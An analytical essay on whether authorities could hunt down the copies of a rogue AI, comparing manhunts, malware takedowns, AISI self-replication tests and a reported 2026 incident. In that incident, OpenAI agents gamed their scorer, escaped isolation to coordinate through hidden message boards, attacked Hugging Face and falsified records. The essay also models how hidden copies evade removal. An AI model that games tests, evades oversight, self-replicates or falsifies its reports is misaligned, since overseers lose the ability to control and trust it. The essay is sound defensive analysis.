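Arresting the author of harmful software may not stop the software. StealC's customers ran their own control servers, in at least 73 separate clusters, according to CyberInsider (2026), so arresting its author would have left all those servers running. Conficker, a program that began spreading by itself in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later, long after its makers had apparently abandoned it. It did little further harm because it needed instructions from people and no longer got any, but an AI that could choose its own next step would not need those instructions.

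Fear of arrest can also lead people to spread harmful software. In September 2016 one of the creators of Mirai, a program that takes over cameras and other household devices, published its code, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later a network of devices infected with Mirai disrupted Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. A frightened sponsor might publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power needs to run it, and a later arrest would not remove the copies other people had made.

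Police should therefore find the copies and the machines running them before the sponsor knows he is a suspect, then seize them the moment they arrest him. They would also need him to talk, because he might know about copies they had missed. Mirai's creators avoided prison after helping investigators identify other suspects, and a similar deal could be worth offering to a sponsor who reveals every copy he knows of.

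## How far the lessons carry over to a rogue AI

Arresting the sponsor of a rogue AI does not stop copies already running on other people's machines. To stop those, hunters have to go after the software itself, using a targeting cycle that armies developed for people, who can be in only one place at a time and take years to train.

Researchers have very little data on how far these lessons apply to a rogue AI. The most useful data come from an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 and from the British government's tests of whether models can copy themselves. Nobody had to search for copies hidden around the world in either case, so most of the comparison with manhunts relies on argument rather than data.

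### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on a long task, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

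Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Most agents that joined the attack were looking for information about how the scorer worked. The 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot". The incident is much better evidence of how copies of an AI organise themselves than of how well they would survive a hunt. The group grew because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so its growth doesn't show how fast an AI could copy itself. The agents also ran on OpenAI's own computers, and although they were outside OpenAI's control, they were not fleeing from it. Some tried to falsify the records of what they had done, but in the cases the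 investigators saw, their written reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the separate skills an AI would need to replicate, meaning to run new copies of itself on other computers. The AI would have to get hold of its own weights, obtain computing power, use it to start a copy and keep that copy running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the institute's 20 tests. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies on new machines and keep them running.

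AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment, with simulated banks and cloud companies where possible. Failure in such tests is more informative than success because, as AISI explains, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do each might still fail at the whole job. If an AI had a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise its chance of at least one success to 75 per cent, although in the real world a failed attempt could alert a bank or a cloud company and make the next attempt harder.

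The institute judged these models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to do so. But the models date from 2025 and scores were rising quickly, so that judgement may not hold for models from late 2026.

### Finding and deleting copies

Some parts of a manhunt change much more than others when the target is a set of copies.

| Part of a manhunt | Militant group | Copies of an AI | Basis for the AI column |
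|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Couriers, phones, informers | Computing power, payments, network traffic | Mostly argument |
| Finishing | Each arrest or killing removes one person | One company may stop many copies at once, but copies elsewhere keep running | Seen only on OpenAI's own machines |
| Exploitation | A prisoner may talk or lie | Hunters can rerun a captured copy, which may not know where the others are | Partly measured |
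| Succession | The new leader may lack skill or authority | The replacement has the same skill but may lack notes and passwords | Partly measured |
| Backlash | Deaths may attract recruits | Copies need no recruits, but people may help them | Argument |
| Hiding | Slower plots, weaker control | Less computing power, slower growth | Argument |

Bin Laden could live without a telephone, but an AI cannot run without chips and electricity. A large model generally needs specialised chips, which somebody has to buy, rent or steal. Hunters found bin Laden by tracking his courier, and they might find a rogue AI through the bill for its rented machines. Cloud companies keep customer records, so investigators with a warrant could check thousands of accounts without following anyone. If the computing power is stolen, there is no bill in the thief's name, but the owner may notice the extra use.

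Even the owner of the machines can be slow to notice what AI agents are doing on them. OpenAI's agents gained full control of the software store on 26 June and were already using it to exchange messages. OpenAI's security investigation began nine days later, on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had caused an outage.

Hunters also need to know that they are looking for AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players took the roles of the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until about a week of game time had passed. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. A government that wrongly blamed a foreign state could lose the help of people who are able to switch off the machines running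 the AI.

Once hunters have found a rogue AI's copies, whoever controls the machines can shut down thousands of them at once, far faster than an army could arrest even hundreds of people. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents using OpenAI's message board stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably shut them down.

However, a copy will keep running if nobody finds the machine it is on. A stored file of weights is even harder to find, because it uses no computing power until someone or something starts it. One such file could restore the whole population of copies, much as TrickBot brought back Emotet after its takedown.

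### How fast hunters have to work

Let N be the number of running copies. Let g be the rate at which they make new copies and h the rate at which hunters remove them, each as a share of the population per day. Then

dN/dt = (g − h)N

and a population that starts with N₀ copies has, after t days,

N = N₀ × exp((g − h)t)

If copies double every 30 days, g is (ln 2)/30, or about 2.3 per cent a day. To shrink the population, hunters must remove more than 2.3 per cent of all copies every day, which means catching the average copy within about 43 days of its creation.

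| Share removed each day | Copies after 90 days, starting from 1,000 | Time until one copy is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | Never |
| 1% | About 3,250 | Never |
| 2.3% | About 1,000 | Never |
| 4% | About 220 | 409 days |
| 8% | About 6 | 121 days |

In the earlier model of militant recruitment, a fixed number of people joined each month whatever the size of the group. Copies of an AI make more copies, so delay does much more harm. Suppose the number of copies grows by 2.3% a day and the hunters can delete 50 a day however many exist. The hunters will win if they start when there are fewer than roughly 2,160 copies (50/0.023), and lose if there are more. They would win against 1,500 copies, but if they waited a month, they would face 3,000 and lose.

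A good average can also hide a failing hunt. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 copies are exposed and hunters remove 10 per cent of those a day, but the other 100 are well hidden and hunters remove only 1 per cent of them. The total falls to about 210 in six weeks, and the hunters might reasonably think they were winning. But the hidden copies have been growing all along, and after a year there are about 12,000 of them. This is the problem of the courier missing from the army's map, with the difference that the courier could not multiply. (The example assumes that hidden copies make equally well-hidden copies, and that the hunters never learn how to find them.)

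Nobody knows what g would be for a real rogue AI, but hunters might be able to lower it. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day, pays $50 a day to rent its machine and needs $430 to set up another copy. Its daily profit of $10 pays for 10/430 of a new copy, so g is 2.3 per cent a day. If stricter checks on customers raised its costs by another $10 a day, g would fall to zero even if nobody deleted any copies. A copy on a stolen machine pays no rent, so the checks would not raise its costs.

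### What a captured copy reveals

Interrogators may need weeks to win over one prisoner. Hunters who capture a working copy of an AI can run it thousands of times to see how it responds to different situations, and they should learn a good deal from the results about every copy with the same weights.

The agents at OpenAI often behaved alike, but not always. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board before the attack, over 90 per cent joined the attack. Two agents had the idea of setting up personal mailboxes, apparently without either having seen the other's. But one agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept attacking but held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because it judged the ethical risk too great. Tests on a captured copy would therefore be a better guide to what most copies will do than to what any particular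 copy will do.

A captured copy may also hold no information about where the others are. In this incident the message board was more valuable, because it recorded which agents had found what and who had given work to whom.

METR's investigators had plenty of material to exploit, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They had six days at OpenAI to study the transcripts, most of which were far too long for a person to read, so they gave much of the reading to other AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. This let them get through the material quickly, whereas McChrystal's staff had left captured papers unread in bags for weeks. But the investigators couldn't fully trust the AI readers. One missed a large amount of data, and another described a plainly malicious action as though it were fairly innocent.

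The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysts lied to them, but could not rule it out. They also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained records that the agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more careful forgeries would have been harder to detect.

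The other 95 per cent or so of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The investigators could not run it again, so they lacked the main advantage of capturing software instead of a person.

### Leaders and their replacements

The message board's founder was an agent that posted a request for help when its task looked impossible. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. Unlike Shining Path's Guzmán, the founder had nothing to lose by helping its successor. The successor already knew how to do the work and only needed to learn what had been done so far.

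A targeting list drawn up on 9 July would have been badly out of date two days later. On 9 July the successor sent roughly a fifth of all the assignments on the board, but by 11 July its share had fallen to about a twentieth as other coordinators became more active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that began with one of its assignments, so it clearly mattered, but it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. One agent that did become a main coordinator had been the first to run its own code on the company's servers.

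All eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July. Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards, but it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to losing them, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment and the attack had found little that would help to trick the scorer. The effect of killing the Tamil Tigers' leader is impossible to isolate for the same reason, since he died in the last days of their war, when much else was going wrong for them.

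The remaining agents soon found new leadership. By 13 July another agent was coordinating work, and that day the group regained administrator access to OpenAI's software store. Hugging Face shut out the remaining attackers the same day, but OpenAI has said that agents kept compromising its systems afterwards. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this later period.

A group that loses a copy loses no skill if other copies have the same weights. It may lose passwords, plans and half-finished work, unless the copy stored these where the others can reach them. A shared store of notes is therefore a more valuable target than a leader, but OpenAI's experience suggests that destroying one may only gain time. On 6 July the company replaced the software store and erased the messages in it. It approved new tests the next day, and by the late afternoon of 8 July some of the newly launched agents had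 set up another message board. These agents worked out how to communicate again in about a day, whereas militants who lose their records and their teachers may lose a skill for years.

### Loyalty and backlash

Deleting a copy of an AI doesn't recruit new copies, so c, the number of recruits per killing in the model of militant recruitment, should be zero. An AI might respond to deletions by copying itself faster, which would raise g, but it would be choosing how to use its resources rather than reacting out of grief or anger.

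The backlash is more likely to come from people. Some might find the AI useful, or think it wrong to destroy it. A sympathiser who keeps a file of its weights could restart thousands of copies, whereas a militant recruit adds only one member to a group. If a sweep for the AI shut down hospitals' and shops' computers by mistake, cloud companies might also resist the next request to search their machines, just as the Americans lost support in Afghanistan by raiding the wrong houses.

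Copies of an AI may have an advantage over militants, whose leaders have to guard against theft and disobedience. The investigators saw no agents try to free-ride on the others' work. Some agents risked ruining their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. In a few cases, other agents pressed them hard to do so.

Much of this cooperation may have come from the agents having the same problem. An AI analyst sorted the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 in helping their peers or the group. Each agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting closely. Copies working for different sponsors, or competing for the same computing power, might cooperate much less.

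The agents also got in each other's way. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an unwanted action. On 13 July some agents began signing their messages digitally to prove who had sent them. At least 19 published the keys needed to check the signatures, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. This suggests that hunters could confuse a population of copies with false messages, as Fellman proposed doing to terrorist cells, at least until the copies learned to check signatures reliably.

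### What hiding costs an AI

The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency probably applies to an AI too. The agents at OpenAI achieved a lot by communicating constantly, but the heavy traffic exposed them in early July. A population that wanted to stay hidden would have to run on fewer machines, communicate less and earn less. Hiding lowers both g and h in the growth equation.

Suppose exposed copies double every 15 days, a growth rate g of 4.6 per cent a day, but hunters remove 8 per cent a day, so the exposed copies die out. Hidden copies double only every 60 days, a g of about 1.2 per cent a day, but hunters remove just 0.5 per cent of them a day, so the hidden population still grows, doubling about every 106 days. The hunters have slowed growth to a seventh of the rate exposed copies would reach if nobody hunted them, but they cannot end the population.

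Hiding would slow an AI less than it slowed bin Laden. It could plan at full speed on one hidden machine, and slow communication would delay it only when it needed other copies or people. It could also wait for years without wearing out its hosts, as bin Laden wore out the two brothers who protected him. But an AI with little computing power cannot easily train a better version of itself, while the companies hunting it release better models every few months. A copy that hid in 2026 might face far more capable hunters in 2028.

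### Whether defenders could win

AI developers and cloud companies control far more computing power than a rogue AI could easily steal or rent, so they could run many more copies of models at least as good as the rogue AI and use them to look for intruders. The more work the rogue AI's copies do, the more machines they need and the easier they are to notice. It might be hard to stop a rogue AI from making money through crime, but it should be easier to stop it from buying large amounts of computing power with that money, because relatively few companies sell that much. As the threat became clearer, governments would also watch sales of new chips more closely.

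Defenders could also limit the damage surviving copies do. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a separate RAND paper that is optimistic about designing safeguards to protect American infrastructure even from a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Judged by the five measures of success for a manhunt, such safeguards would reduce the AI's capability without eliminating the AI.

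The opposing argument predates the incident at OpenAI. In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents earn money, obtain computing power and multiply beyond anyone's control. It found no decisive barrier to the agents becoming numerous, and thought the authorities could struggle to shut down copies spread over many small, hidden sites. METR relied on reasoning and rough estimates rather than an experiment. AISI's tests have since shown that models were getting better at several of the steps, but not that any model could complete the whole process.

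Defenders also have to cooperate across borders, and some won't. If companies with 95 per cent of the world's suitable chips removed every copy of the AI they found, it could still copy itself on the remaining 5 per cent until it ran out of room. A country that refused to help would give the AI somewhere to recover, as Pakistan did for the Taliban.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) supposes that an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity. He examines three extreme options that the United States could use alone and at short notice, and finds none of them reliable.

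The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics below. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth, and data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war. Damage to power grids might also harm people more than the AI, especially if the AI had protected machines or backups.

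Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate, but it would also cut off essential services. The shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the network has many alternative routes. The last option is to release other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for resources. Vermeer calls this more targeted but speculative, and warns that the hunters might get out of control. The incident at OpenAI gives that warning some support, since the model that helped METR investigate the attack had also taken part in it.

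Vermeer concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and on joint planning before a crisis. His study is strong evidence against relying on a last-minute technical fix. It is much weaker evidence against an ordinary hunt, because he deliberately leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI and local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. Those local measures are closer to what police and cloud companies would try first.

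The defenders could probably keep a rogue AI of roughly human ability small if they acted early and most cloud companies helped, since the AI would need machines and money that other people control. Being sure that they had deleted the last copy would be much harder. Neither the history of manhunts nor the incident at OpenAI gives much reason to think they would succeed against an AI far more capable than their own models.
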